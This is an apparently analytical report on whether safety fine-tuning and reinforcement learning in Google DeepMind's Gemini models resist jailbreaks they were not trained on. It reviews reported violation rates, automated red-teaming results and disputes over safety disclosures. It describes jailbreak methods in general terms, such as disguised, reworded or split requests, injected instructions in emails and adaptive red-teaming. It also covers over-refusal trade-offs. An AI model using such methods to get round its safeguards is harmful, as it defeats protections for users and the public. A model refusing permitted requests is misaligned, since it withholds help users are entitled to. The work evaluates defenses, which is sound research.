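# What Google DeepMind's Gemini and Gemma reports show about safety training generalizing to new attacks

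## Safety training, unseen attacks and what would count as evidence

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini and Gemma families of AI models. Gemini models are closed. Google keeps their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) on its own machines, and people use the models through Google's services. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists these services, which include the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and an interface that lets other companies build Gemini into their own products. The family is now in its fourth generation. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a new version on 10 November 2026 for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Gemma models are open, so anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and train them further. Google DeepMind publishes the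 Gemma 4 models under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use and modification.

Google trains these models to refuse some requests. Gemini's safety policies, as given in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Under the same policies, the model should refuse only when no answer could help the user without breaking a rule. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to withhold. Developers can train against the jailbreaks they know, but that training may not work against jailbreaks they don't know. Public information on whether it does is spread across three kinds of document.

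The longest documents are technical reports, which the company publishes for each model family, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares them to academic papers. A model card is a short document that accompanies a release and describes the model's training, evaluation and limits. The company sometimes revises its cards, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the public index, lists the Gemini 4 Argon card as last updated on 13 October 2026. Safety reports grew out of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the company's procedure for judging whether a model is nearing capability levels that could enable severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a search for scenarios in which the model could meaningfully help malicious actors with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear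 weapons. Safety reports have since widened in scope, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on model training, safeguards that run while the model answers, monitoring after launch and robustness to attack. The company doesn't produce any of these documents to compare training methods, so a reader who wants to know what one stage of training added has to infer it from numbers published for other purposes.

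### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network's weights to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text, code and other material. Google filters this collection under its strictest safety policies. The resulting network can continue almost any text, including harmful text, and does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

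Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the habit by example. The developer collects pairs of a prompt *x* and a target answer *y*. For an ordinary prompt the target is a helpful answer; for a harmful one it is a refusal. Training then minimizes a loss. In a form equivalent to the one in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), it is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

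Here *D* is the set of pairs, |*D*| is the number of pairs, and π is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the whole target answer after reading the prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the example's tokens. It therefore trains the model to imitate the examples, without measuring whether an answer is harmful. Still, Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023, in work that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites, that a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

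Google creates its example answers by finding and correcting the model's failures. People and automated tools test the current model with adversarial prompts. When the model breaks a policy or refuses a request it could have met, Google produces a better answer, partly through automated recipes and partly through human revision. It repeats the process with successive versions of the model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes where the answers come from. The model writes its own answer to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number *R*, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected score:

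$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

In the SFT formula *y* is a fixed example, while in the RL formula it is a sample from the model itself, so RL acts on mistakes the model makes. *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) points out that SFT does not optimize directly for an abstract aim such as harmlessness. RL can optimize for such an aim, which no single example captures, if the score tracks it.

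The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgments to predict which answers people prefer. Google combines a reward model with what it calls a Critic. To build the reward model, Google gathers prompts from exchanges between people and models or between two models, generates several responses to each prompt, and has people compare them. The Critic is a language model that grades responses against a written rubric. It needs no new human data, even when Google revises the rubric.

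Scoring a model only on refusals would teach it to refuse everything, so developers also score helpfulness, and the two aims conflict. Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for this conflict. During RL, the model that served as Beam's safety teacher became 8.3% more likely to refuse harmful requests, relative to the SFT model, and 10.5% less likely to comply with harmless ones. A later training stage lowered the refusal rate by 4.4% and raised the compliance rate by 9.9%.

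### Attacks that the training did not contain

Researchers measure resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacks in a set, that succeed by a stated criterion. *AlphaAlign* (2025), a study of RL for safety, first checks for refusals and then uses a separate safety classifier to judge the answer. A test that counted every non-refusal as a success could give a different rate for the same model.

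A static attack is a prompt that the tester fixes in advance and sends unchanged to every model. An adaptive attack changes with the model or defense under test, typically because an attacking program reads the model's answers and rewrites its prompt. *AlphaAlign* reports on the two kinds separately, with good reason. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. It found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defenses that had done well on a static test set.

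An unseen attack is one of a kind that the developer used neither to train the model nor to tune its defenses. It need not be adaptive, since even a static prompt from an old public collection is unseen if training happened to leave out its kind. An adaptive search is not unseen if the developer trained on what such searches produce. Testing on new prompts is not enough to make an attack unseen. If a developer holds a thousand prompts out of the training data, but they disguise their requests in the same ways as the training prompts, a good result shows only that the model has learned those disguises. Whether an attack is unseen can also change between versions of Gemini, because Google uses automated red teaming (ART), in which one model searches for prompts that make another misbehave, and turns the failures into training data for later versions.

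Unseen attacks are hard to resist because they pursue the same harmful aim in a new form. The literature review in *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) describes attacks that add machine-optimized text, reword a request until it looks legitimate, or split it into innocent-looking parts. A model that has only learned which wordings to refuse will miss these attacks. It has to recognize the harmful aim in forms that did not appear in its training examples.

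Some researchers expect RL to generalize to new attacks better than imitation does. A model can imitate refusals well by tying them to the wording of the training prompts. RL scores the outcomes of many different attempts, so it favors whatever feature the score tracks, which in safety training should be the harm itself. The best-known evidence comes from outside safety. Chu and colleagues (2025; summarized in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. SFT did well on the training tasks but poorly on variants. RL with a reward for the final outcome carried over to the variants, although it needed a round of SFT first to stabilize the answer format. A theorem in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also supports RL. In a simplified setting with *K* possible answers to a problem, the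 RL-trained model's error on unfamiliar prompts is of order 1/*K*³, whatever mixture of answers those prompts call for, because RL explores and spreads its probability evenly over the answers. In safety training, *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that imitation gave inconsistent results for reasoning models. One set of example answers made them safer, while two others did little or made them worse.

Others doubt that the advantage comes from RL. RL scores only answers to its training prompts, so it gives no score for handling a disguise that is missing from them. RL may also only change how often a model uses behaviors it already has. In that case, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues, safety training could fit the patterns it covered and miss unknown ones. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that some of the comparisons behind the slogan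 "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" used short SFT runs, and that others used SFT examples without worked-out reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT matches or beats RL when the data is suitable. Even under the theorem in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, SFT can generalize to any answer that makes up at least 1/log *K* of its training data. The result closest to jailbreaks involves no RL. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) replaced standard refusal examples with questions and answers written around a safe role for the model to take on, including only a limited number of jailbreak prompts. The resulting models generalized better to unseen jailbreak domains than models with standard SFT, and refused fewer harmless requests. The RL method in *SAVeR²* (2026), by comparison, brought only a small gain on a test of moral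 choices outside its training tasks.

For jailbreaks, the doubts about RL generalizing seem stronger than the case for it, if only because the strongest evidence for RL comes from tasks with a checkable answer, such as card games, which nobody redesigns to make the model fail. In safety training, the score is often a learned estimate of what people would approve of, and attackers look for the prompts on which the training went wrong. Transfer from card games to jailbreaks is therefore a guess that only measurements on the models themselves can settle.

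### The model and the system around it

Google's products add safeguards to Gemini beyond the model's training. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) distinguishes SFT and RL, which change the model, from "out-of-model mitigations" such as safety filters and conditional system instructions. For business customers, Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes filters that they cannot configure, content filters with adjustable thresholds, and the option of using Gemini itself as a filter. People and programs also monitor how accounts behave. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google DeepMind's safeguards included monitoring usage for egregious misuse and limiting or disabling abusive accounts.

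Developers build these layers because they do not trust training to be enough on its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says that current training techniques are not robust enough, so it turns to monitors that detect harmful requests during use. The *Second Key Update* of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the general strategy defence-in-depth.

Layered defenses make a product safer, but they also make it harder to judge how well the model's safety training works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 attacks get past one model's training and a filter stops 36 of them. The system's attack success rate (ASR) is 4%. If only 8 attacks get past another model's training and a weaker filter stops 4, the ASR is also 4%, even though the second model let through one-fifth as many attacks. If the rate later falls to 1%, the cause may be a better filter,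 with no change in the model. Account enforcement can also lower the number of successful attacks without changing any of the model's answers, because it can cut off an attacker after a few tries.

A test of what training did has to be run on the model directly, without other defenses around it. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini this way and noted that real deployments add guardrails, which affect how often attacks succeed. Outsiders can test Gemma this way too, because they have the weights and can run the model without filters. With Gemini, they usually cannot tell whether the model or a layer around it stopped an attack. The attack success rate for the whole system is the right measure of how dangerous a product is, but it cannot show whether RL generalizes.

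### Four numbers

Let *S* be the ASR on attack types that the developer used in training, and *U* the ASR on unseen types. Showing that RL generalizes further than imitation requires both rates for a model after SFT alone, and both again for the same model after RL. The figures below are invented to show why.

| Invented example | *S*: attack types used in training | *U*: unseen attack types | Gap between *U* and *S* |
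|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| After RL, case A | 2% | 37% | 35 points |
| After RL, case B | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

RL made the model safer in both cases, but in case A it helped mostly against familiar attacks. *S* fell by three fifths and *U* by less than a tenth, the gap between them did not change, and new kinds of attack still succeed more than a third of the time. In case B, *U* fell by 28 points, or 70% of its starting value, and most of the gap closed, so only case B supports the claim.

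Leaving out any part of the table hides the difference. If a developer published only *S*, it would report a fall from 5% to 2% in both cases. If it published only the final *U* for case B, readers couldn't tell whether *U* was already 12% before RL, which would mean RL added no protection against unseen attacks. If it published only *U* before and after RL, readers would see an improvement but couldn't compare it with the improvement on familiar attacks.

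The *S* column is hard to interpret when the rates are near zero. A rate of 5% can fall by at most 5 points, so any larger fall in *U* will look like superior generalization if the comparison is in points. Comparing proportions does not solve the problem, because the counts are so small. With 100 attacks, 5% and 2% mean five successes and two, and the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 2% to 11% and from 1% to 7%, so the apparent fall of three fifths could be chance. If familiar attacks almost never succeed against either version of a model, both have learned to resist them, but the column cannot show which learned more. Testers can address this with harder examples of the familiar types or more attempts per request. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries.

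Even for a table like case B, the tester must use the same criterion for success and the same number of attempts on both versions. An adaptive attack must also be run separately against each version, since prompts tuned to the SFT version may fail on the RL version only because they were tuned to a different version. The tester also needs the refusal rate on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an *S* and a *U* of zero. The figures for Beam show that RL can move a model some way towards refusing everything.

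Data is the harder problem, because an RL stage usually brings new prompts along with a new method. If those prompts include some of the supposedly unseen attack types, *U* no longer measures performance on unseen attacks. If they don't, a fall in *U* may still come from the extra safety data rather than from RL, and further SFT on the same data could have worked just as well. The results of Pang and colleagues make this plausible. A third version of the model, given further SFT on the prompts that RL used, would serve as a control to separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

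Google's model cards typically compare a production model, the version released after all training stages, with the previous production model. Both have been through SFT and RL, and they may also differ in design, size and pretraining data. A difference between them can be good for users without filling any of the four cells. Filling those cells requires testing an SFT-only version of Gemini, which the public cannot access, so the work falls largely to Google's own researchers.

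## The Gemini 1.0 to 2.5 technical reports

Between 2023 and 2025, Google published technical reports on Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5. Each report has a safety section that explains how Google trained the models to refuse and how it tested them. For all three, Google kept some test prompts out of training, but it published few of the results as numbers.

### Gemini 1.0

For the first generation, Google listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and ungrounded medical advice, and collected prompts likely to provoke each of them. According to *Gemini* (2023), policy experts and engineers wrote some of these prompts based on failures they had seen. Language models generated others from policy instructions and keywords, and automated red teaming (ART) supplied prompts that had made a model break the rules.

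For SFT, Google paired the prompts with safe and helpful answers. People supplied some of the answers, and a language model produced others by a method loosely based on Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its drafts to fit written principles. Google used variants of its own content policy as the principles. For the RL stage that followed, Google added safety comparisons to the reward model's training data, choosing the prompts from observed failures and from its list of policies.

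According to the report, RL brought further gains over SFT alone. On image understanding, raters compared a model trained with both SFT and RL to one trained with SFT only, and favored the RL model by an average of 0.223 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. So Google had models from before and after RL to compare, but it published no such comparison for safety.

A passage on "fast mitigation and generalization" comes closest to a claim about new attacks. Google wanted to fix newly discovered kinds of harmful prompt quickly and have each fix work on other kinds too, but found it hard to do both. It therefore generated training examples by having a model reason step by step from the safety policies, so that "the models operate in the space of safety policy concepts" instead of learning from one harmful example at a time. If this worked, SFT would be teaching the rule behind the examples, but Google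 gives no number to show that it did.

Google also reports that safety examples made only of text were "ineffective" against harmful prompts that combined text and images, so it built separate training sets for those prompts. This is a small version of the problem with unseen attacks, because the harmful aim was the same and only its form had changed. The finding is about SFT, and Google doesn't report whether RL on text had the same weakness.

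The content-safety tests ran on the model without filters, so they measured the effect of training. A language model wrote adversarial prompts in 12 languages, starting from seeds that human testers had collected and checked. People then filtered and rewrote the prompts, and Google split them into a development set for improving the model and an assurance set for governance and review. A group outside the development team ran the assurance tests and gave that team only general findings.

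The model had not been trained on the assurance prompts, but they came from the same pool as the development prompts. Requests in the two sets were probably disguised in similar ways, so the assurance set did not test the model against new kinds of attack.

Google reported "sequential improvement over time" in the policy violation rate, which is the share of a model's answers that break the developer's content rules on a given set of prompts. It published neither the rate nor the size of the improvement. Separate tests of Gemini Advanced, a chatbot built on the largest 1.0 model, produced more than 100,000 ratings, but Google published no violation rate from those either. Human red teamers, who play the part of attackers, found that early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, and Google says it addressed this in later versions. They also found that a December 2023 version failed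 more often under highly adversarial prompts than under milder ones. One would expect this of almost any model, and without rates it doesn't show how much protection the training provided.

### Gemini 1.5

For Gemini 1.5 in 2024, Google again combined SFT with RL from human feedback in its safety training, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *The Gemini 1.5 Report*. Google used the Constitutional AI approach to make new SFT examples where the model had given a harmful answer or refused a harmless request. It judged the answers in its tests with automatic classifiers instead of human raters.

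Google tested jailbreaks more extensively for the 1.5 report than for its predecessor, using three levels of attacker access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, and a grey-box attacker also sees the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. In the white-box tests, attackers could inspect the internals of Gemini 1.0 Nano, a small model from the previous generation. Mowshowitz thought the improvement was not very meaningful apart from one 51% figure, and considered even that "a long way from stopping a determined opponent". Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, could still break Gemini 1.5 Pro in under an hour.

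A different department ran assurance tests on withheld data, as before. Mowshowitz, reviewing Google's account of its process, asked "Where are the results?" about the red teaming, the external evaluations and the assurance evaluations. The report did include findings from the external and assurance evaluations later on, but they mostly concerned dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack skills. Pliny's success is an anecdote about one expert, but it suggests that a model could improve by a large percentage against Google's own attacks and still have little protection against someone who invents new ones.

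### Reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5

The 2025 report covers the 2.0 and 2.5 models. Google calls its method Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback (RL\*F). The reward combines scores from a reward model and from the Critic, the language model that grades by rubric. Google writes that the reward model "amortizes human preference data", meaning that Google collects human judgments once and the reward model uses what it learned from them to score all the new answers produced in training.

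Training rewards an answer for following the content policies and for helping the user. Google chooses RL prompts to cover its safety policies and common uses of the model, and runs automated tests throughout training to catch declines in safety or other qualities. It does not publish the rubrics, the relative weight of the two rewards, or the share of RL prompts that contain jailbreaks.

These details would affect how the model handles unseen attacks. The Critic grades the answer, and weapon-making instructions look much the same however the user disguises the request, so a good rubric could penalize them under any disguise. That helps only if the training prompts contain enough disguises to get the model to produce such instructions during RL.

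Google also used more computing power for RL in Gemini 2.5 than in Gemini 1.5. Comparing the two generations can't isolate the effect of the extra RL, because Google also changed the architecture and the pretraining data, worked on the quality of the SFT data, and trained the 2.5 models to reason before they answer.

### Safety scores without starting rates

The 2.5 report gives its main safety results as changes from the corresponding Gemini 1.5 model. Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Pro models, and Flash-Lite is smaller still. A minus sign in the first three rows means fewer violations, and a plus sign in the last row means a more helpful model.

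| Automated test | 2.0 Flash-Lite vs 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash vs 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash vs 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro vs 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, English text | −14.3% | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Violations, text in multiple languages | −7.3% | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Violations, prompts with images | +4.6% | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −19.7% | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

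Google describes the 2.0 models as "substantially safer" than the 1.5 models but says they refused too many harmless requests. The table is consistent with this, since 2.0 Flash-Lite had the largest fall in English violations and also lost the most helpfulness. Some of the safety gain in the 2.0 models may therefore have come from refusing more requests of all kinds. Google trained the 2.5 models to refuse less. They were more helpful than the 1.5 models and still broke the rules less often on English text, though 2.5 Pro's violations fell by less than one percent.

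None of these figures shows how often a model broke the rules, because Google doesn't give the older model's violation rate. Google also doesn't specify whether a change of 10% means a tenth of the old rate or ten percentage points. If the older model broke the rules on 40% of prompts, a 10% fall would bring the rate to 36% under the first reading and 30% under the second. The difference matters more when the starting rate is low. A rate of 12% would fall to 10.8% or 2%, so the first reading would leave more than five times as many violations as the second.

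In its model cards from the same spring, Google describes similar figures as "absolute" percentage changes, which suggests percentage points. If the technical report uses points too, 1.5 Flash must have broken the rules on at least 14.3% of the English prompts, because a rate can't fall below zero. Its rate could have been much higher, since a fall of 14.3 points could take a model from 15% to under 1% or from 60% to about 46%. Google still reports changes this way. Its 2026 model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a change of −3.9% in text violations against Gemini 3 Flash.

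Changes to the tests make the figures even harder to interpret. In its May 2025 model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported a change of −8.6% in text violations relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and −2.8% for prompts with images. The technical report uses the same baseline but gives −0.9% for English text and +1.8% for images. Google says it updated the text tests "for enhanced safety coverage" and that the new results are not comparable with older ones. This explanation does not cover the image test, where the result changed from a decrease to an increase.

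The text improvement may be smaller because the model had improved mainly on the kind of prompt in the old test, which would be a sign of poor generalization. But Google may have changed the model between May and the technical report, or the new test may score the same answers differently. Running both versions of the test on one fixed model would have settled the question.

The 2.5 models did better in the held-out assurance tests, though Google again describes the results without giving figures. It found lower violation rates than for the 1.5 and 2.0 families in most types of input. Prompts with images had a relatively high rate, and rates tended to be slightly higher when the model's reasoning was visible. In the automated tests, by contrast, 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash in all three violation rows. Different prompts could explain the disagreement. Google updates the assurance prompts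 as risks change, which probably keeps them more current than a fixed set but, as it acknowledges, makes strict comparison between families difficult. It doesn't report whether the updates added new kinds of attack.

### Automated red teaming

Google did publish violation rates for its automated red teaming (ART), which it set up as a game between attackers and a target model. The attackers are Gemini models prompted to make the target break a safety policy or give an unhelpful answer. They write in ordinary language and have no access to the target's internals. Other Gemini models act as judges, and the attackers use the judges' scores to improve their next attempts. Google steers ART with policy guidelines, trending topics and past incidents, and ART can generate thousands of useful examples an hour.

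| Violations found by ART | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 43.5% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% |

Between 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, the rate of dangerous-content violations fell by 19.2 points, or 44%. Between 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, it fell by 11.4 points, or 30%. All of the Flash improvement had happened by 2.0 Flash, and the rate for 2.5 Flash was 1.7 points higher. Google doesn't report how many attacks each rate is based on. If each model faced 1,000 attacks, chance could easily explain the 1.7-point rise but not the fall for Pro.

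These figures are the strongest evidence on robustness in the content-safety part of the report, because the attacks are adaptive and the report gives the actual rates. A determined search still often succeeded against even the best of these models. The 24.3% rate comes from attackers looking for failures, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get dangerous content.

The figures are much weaker evidence about unseen attacks. Google turns what ART finds into training data, so later models have probably trained on attacks much like those in the test. The attackers and judges are also Gemini models, which may miss tricks that a person would think of. These rates are closer to measuring *S*, the success rate of familiar attacks in the four-number test, than *U*, the rate for unseen ones. They also come only from production models, so they can't show what RL added to SFT.

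English text violations barely changed between 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro on the automated tests, but dangerous-content violations fell sharply under ART. This may be because the automated tests cover all the content policies, including those on sexual and hateful content, where Google's reviewers found most of the new violations. Training on ART's findings may also have made the models better at resisting ART in particular. The published figures are compatible with both explanations.

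Google describes these results in broad terms, writing that the 2.5 models "maintain robust safety metrics" based on the numbers in the two tables above. It also credits ART with "enabling red teaming to evaluate known and unknown issues at scale". This is a claim about what the attackers can discover, and Google doesn't report how many unknown issues they found. Its most direct claim of better resistance to attack is about instructions hidden in emails and documents, a different problem for which it added separate adversarial training.

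### The decline in Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google's safety figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash drew more attention than any others from that spring because they were worse than those for 2.0 Flash, the model it replaced. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), as updated on 26 June, compares both the April preview and the final version with 2.0 Flash. Violations rose by 4.1% for text and 9.6% for prompts with images in the preview, and by 8.7% and 12.9% in the final version. In the multilingual test, violations fell by 0.49% in the preview but rose by 1.55% in the final version. Instruction following improved by 30.1% in the preview and 33.5% in the final version.

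*Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, on the news site AiNews, reported the preview figure for text as a "4.1% regression". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), gave it as "4.1% more unsafe text". The card calls the changes absolute, so the summary probably understates the decline. If 2.0 Flash had broken the rules on 10% of prompts, a 4.1% increase would bring the rate to 10.4%, while an increase of 4.1 percentage points would bring it to 14.1%. If the card's figures are percentage points, the automated test also must have flagged at least 8.7% of the final version's text answers and 12.9% of its answers to prompts with images.

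Google attributed the change to its work on instruction following, which trained the model to answer requests that earlier models wrongly refused. A model that answers more requests has more chances to break a rule. Google's staff also reviewed the answers flagged by the automated test and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". They found that the real violations came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. On the held-out assurance tests, Google found content safety similar to 2.0 Flash's.

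The explanation is plausible, since instruction following and violations rose together, both from 2.0 Flash to the preview and from the preview to the final version. But Google doesn't report how many answers its staff reviewed or what share were false positives. If false positives were common, they also cast doubt on the improvements that Google measured with automated tests, and Google describes no similar review of those results. The size of the decline is also uncertain. If the technical report's figures are in points, 2.5 Flash is 4.5 points above 2.0 Flash on English text, about half the gap in the card.

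The decline is also weak evidence about jailbreaks. According to Google, the users in these tests asked openly for content near the edge of the rules, and the model had become more willing to provide it. A model could become more permissive about historical fiction and stay just as resistant to disguised requests for weapon instructions. The similar ART rates for 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash on dangerous content are some evidence of this.

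### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results, according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information*, by the campaign group PauseAI. Critics accused the company of breaking its promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the state of the art, including the results of adversarial testing, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). It made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google first replied that the model was an "experimental" release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page model card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and pointed to its lack of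 red-teaming details (quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan, 2025). He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until the full release.

Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the model family was generally available. That report, written in June, added the ART rates, a description of RL\*F and an account of outside testing. The outside groups mainly tested a preview from 6 May, six weeks after the first public release, and did not test the final version. They could turn off the safety filters, and one group measured how far the model complied with harmful requests, but Google published no compliance rate. The dispute continued into August, when Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*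 (2025) reported the company's reply that it was meeting its Seoul commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers of Gemini 2.5.

### Undisclosed training data

Even with a complete set of violation rates, outsiders couldn't tell which attacks were new to the models, because they don't know which attacks Google used in training. The December 2025 transparency index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models awards a developer one point for each item it discloses adequately. The index's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google 5 of the 20 points for information about training data.

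Google named the model families that generate its synthetic data and explained what the data is for, both of which are relevant to safety training. The uses include adversarial prompts for SFT and some of the prompts for RL, but Google has not published the content of those prompts.

Google received no points for disclosing who creates its new human data, what instructions those people receive, or how large the training set is. It also did not name an outside party with direct access to the data. Its main reason for withholding these details was security, arguing that detailed reporting "provides a roadmap for attackers to reconstruct, infer or manipulate the training data". This argument has some merit for safety data, because attackers could use a list of the jailbreaks in the training set to work out which ones were missing.

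Because of this secrecy, nobody outside Google can be sure that an attack was absent from Gemini's training. A researcher may invent a jailbreak that Gemini resists, but ART may have generated something similar months earlier. A successful attack is easier to interpret, since it shows that the training failed to stop it, whether or not the training included similar ones.

Google could run the four-number test without publishing its training data by leaving one family of jailbreaks out of both SFT and RL and describing that family only in general terms.

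## The Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 model cards and safety reports

Google published the Gemini 3 Pro model card along with the model in November 2025, whereas the Gemini 2.5 Pro card came three weeks after that model's first public release. The new card compares the two models on five automated tests. Three measure how often answers break the content policies, one measures the tone of refusals, and one measures how often the model refuses borderline requests that it could have answered safely. Google calls the results absolute changes, presumably in percentage points. Google DeepMind reports the same five tests in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the baseline, and in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), with Gemini 3 Pro as the baseline.

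| Automated test | 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro | 3 Flash vs 2.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro vs 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −10.4% | −3.1% | +0.10% |
| Violations, text in multiple languages | +0.2% | +0.1% | +0.11% |
| Violations, prompts with images | +3.1% | −2.3% | −0.33% |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% | +3.8% | +0.02% |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% | −10.4% | −0.08% |

A positive change is an improvement only for tone. On text, Gemini 3 Pro's violations fell by 10.4 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the test must have flagged more than a tenth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Google again leaves out both models' actual rates.

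The results for other languages and for images are better evidence about generalization, because a harmful request in another language, or one that comes with a picture, has the same aim in a different form. Gemini 3 Pro improved on text, but its violations rose by 0.2 points across languages and by 3.1 points on prompts with images. If it had become better at recognizing the harm itself, some of the improvement on text should have carried over. Gemini 3 Flash improved on images but not across languages. Google had found with Gemini 1.0 that text-only safety examples didn't protect the model against harmful prompts with images, and Gemini 3 Pro's result on images could reflect the same weakness. The evidence is thin, though. Each test has its own prompts, and violations across languages may already have been too rare to fall much further. Google also doesn't describe any of these as jailbreak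 tests.

Gemini 3 Pro refused more harmless requests than its predecessor, by 3.7 points. Google reports the change with a plus sign, and two details indicate that this means more refusals, even though Google describes the test as measuring the model's ability to answer borderline prompts. A footnote says a positive number is an improvement only for tone and instruction following, and Google marks the result "non-egregious", a label it otherwise uses only for losses. Some of the fall in the model's text violations may therefore come from a general shift towards refusing. Gemini 3 Flash's text violations fell by 3.1 points and its unjustified refusals by 10.4, so extra caution can't explain its improvement.

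Google concludes that Gemini 3 Pro is better than its predecessor on safety and tone, and still makes few unjustified refusals. The tone score supports the claim of improvement, but only one of the three safety scores does. As with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Google doesn't define "egregious" and again gives no count for either group. The counts matter because a mild violation is still an answer that Google trained the model not to give, whereas a false positive is an acceptable answer that was wrongly flagged. If false positives account for the 3.1-point rise on images, Gemini 3 Pro may be no worse than its predecessor on such prompts.

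### Jailbreaks in the Gemini 3 Pro card

Google lists SFT and RL from human and critic feedback among the safety measures for Gemini 3 Pro, alongside data filtering and safety filters in its products. It doesn't estimate how much each one contributed. The RL data included multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The best evidence that RL generalizes comes from similar tasks with checkable answers, but Google doesn't connect this data to safety. Because Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model, its differences from 2.5 Pro combine the effects of a new architecture, new data and new training.

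Specialist teams from outside the development team attacked the model by hand and passed high-level findings back to the developers. They found that its content safety was similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google had also widened their search to include problems outside its strict policies, and they found "no egregious concerns" there. Google used automated red teaming (ART) to supplement the manual attacks and the static tests.

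Google names jailbreaks as one of Gemini 3 Pro's two main risks, describing them as "improved compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro but still an open research problem". The other is that the model may get worse over many turns of conversation. The card contains no attack success rate for jailbreaks, and Google doesn't specify which attacks the improvement covers or how large it is. Its June technical report was more informative because it included ART rates for dangerous content, and a rate for Gemini 3 Pro would have extended that series. But Google is franker in the card than in the June report, which made broad claims.

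### Cards that refer to other cards

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's evaluation approach, safety policies, training data, known limitations, and risks and mitigations. The only new safety information is the five changes in the table, a short note on human red teaming, and updated results on dangerous capabilities.

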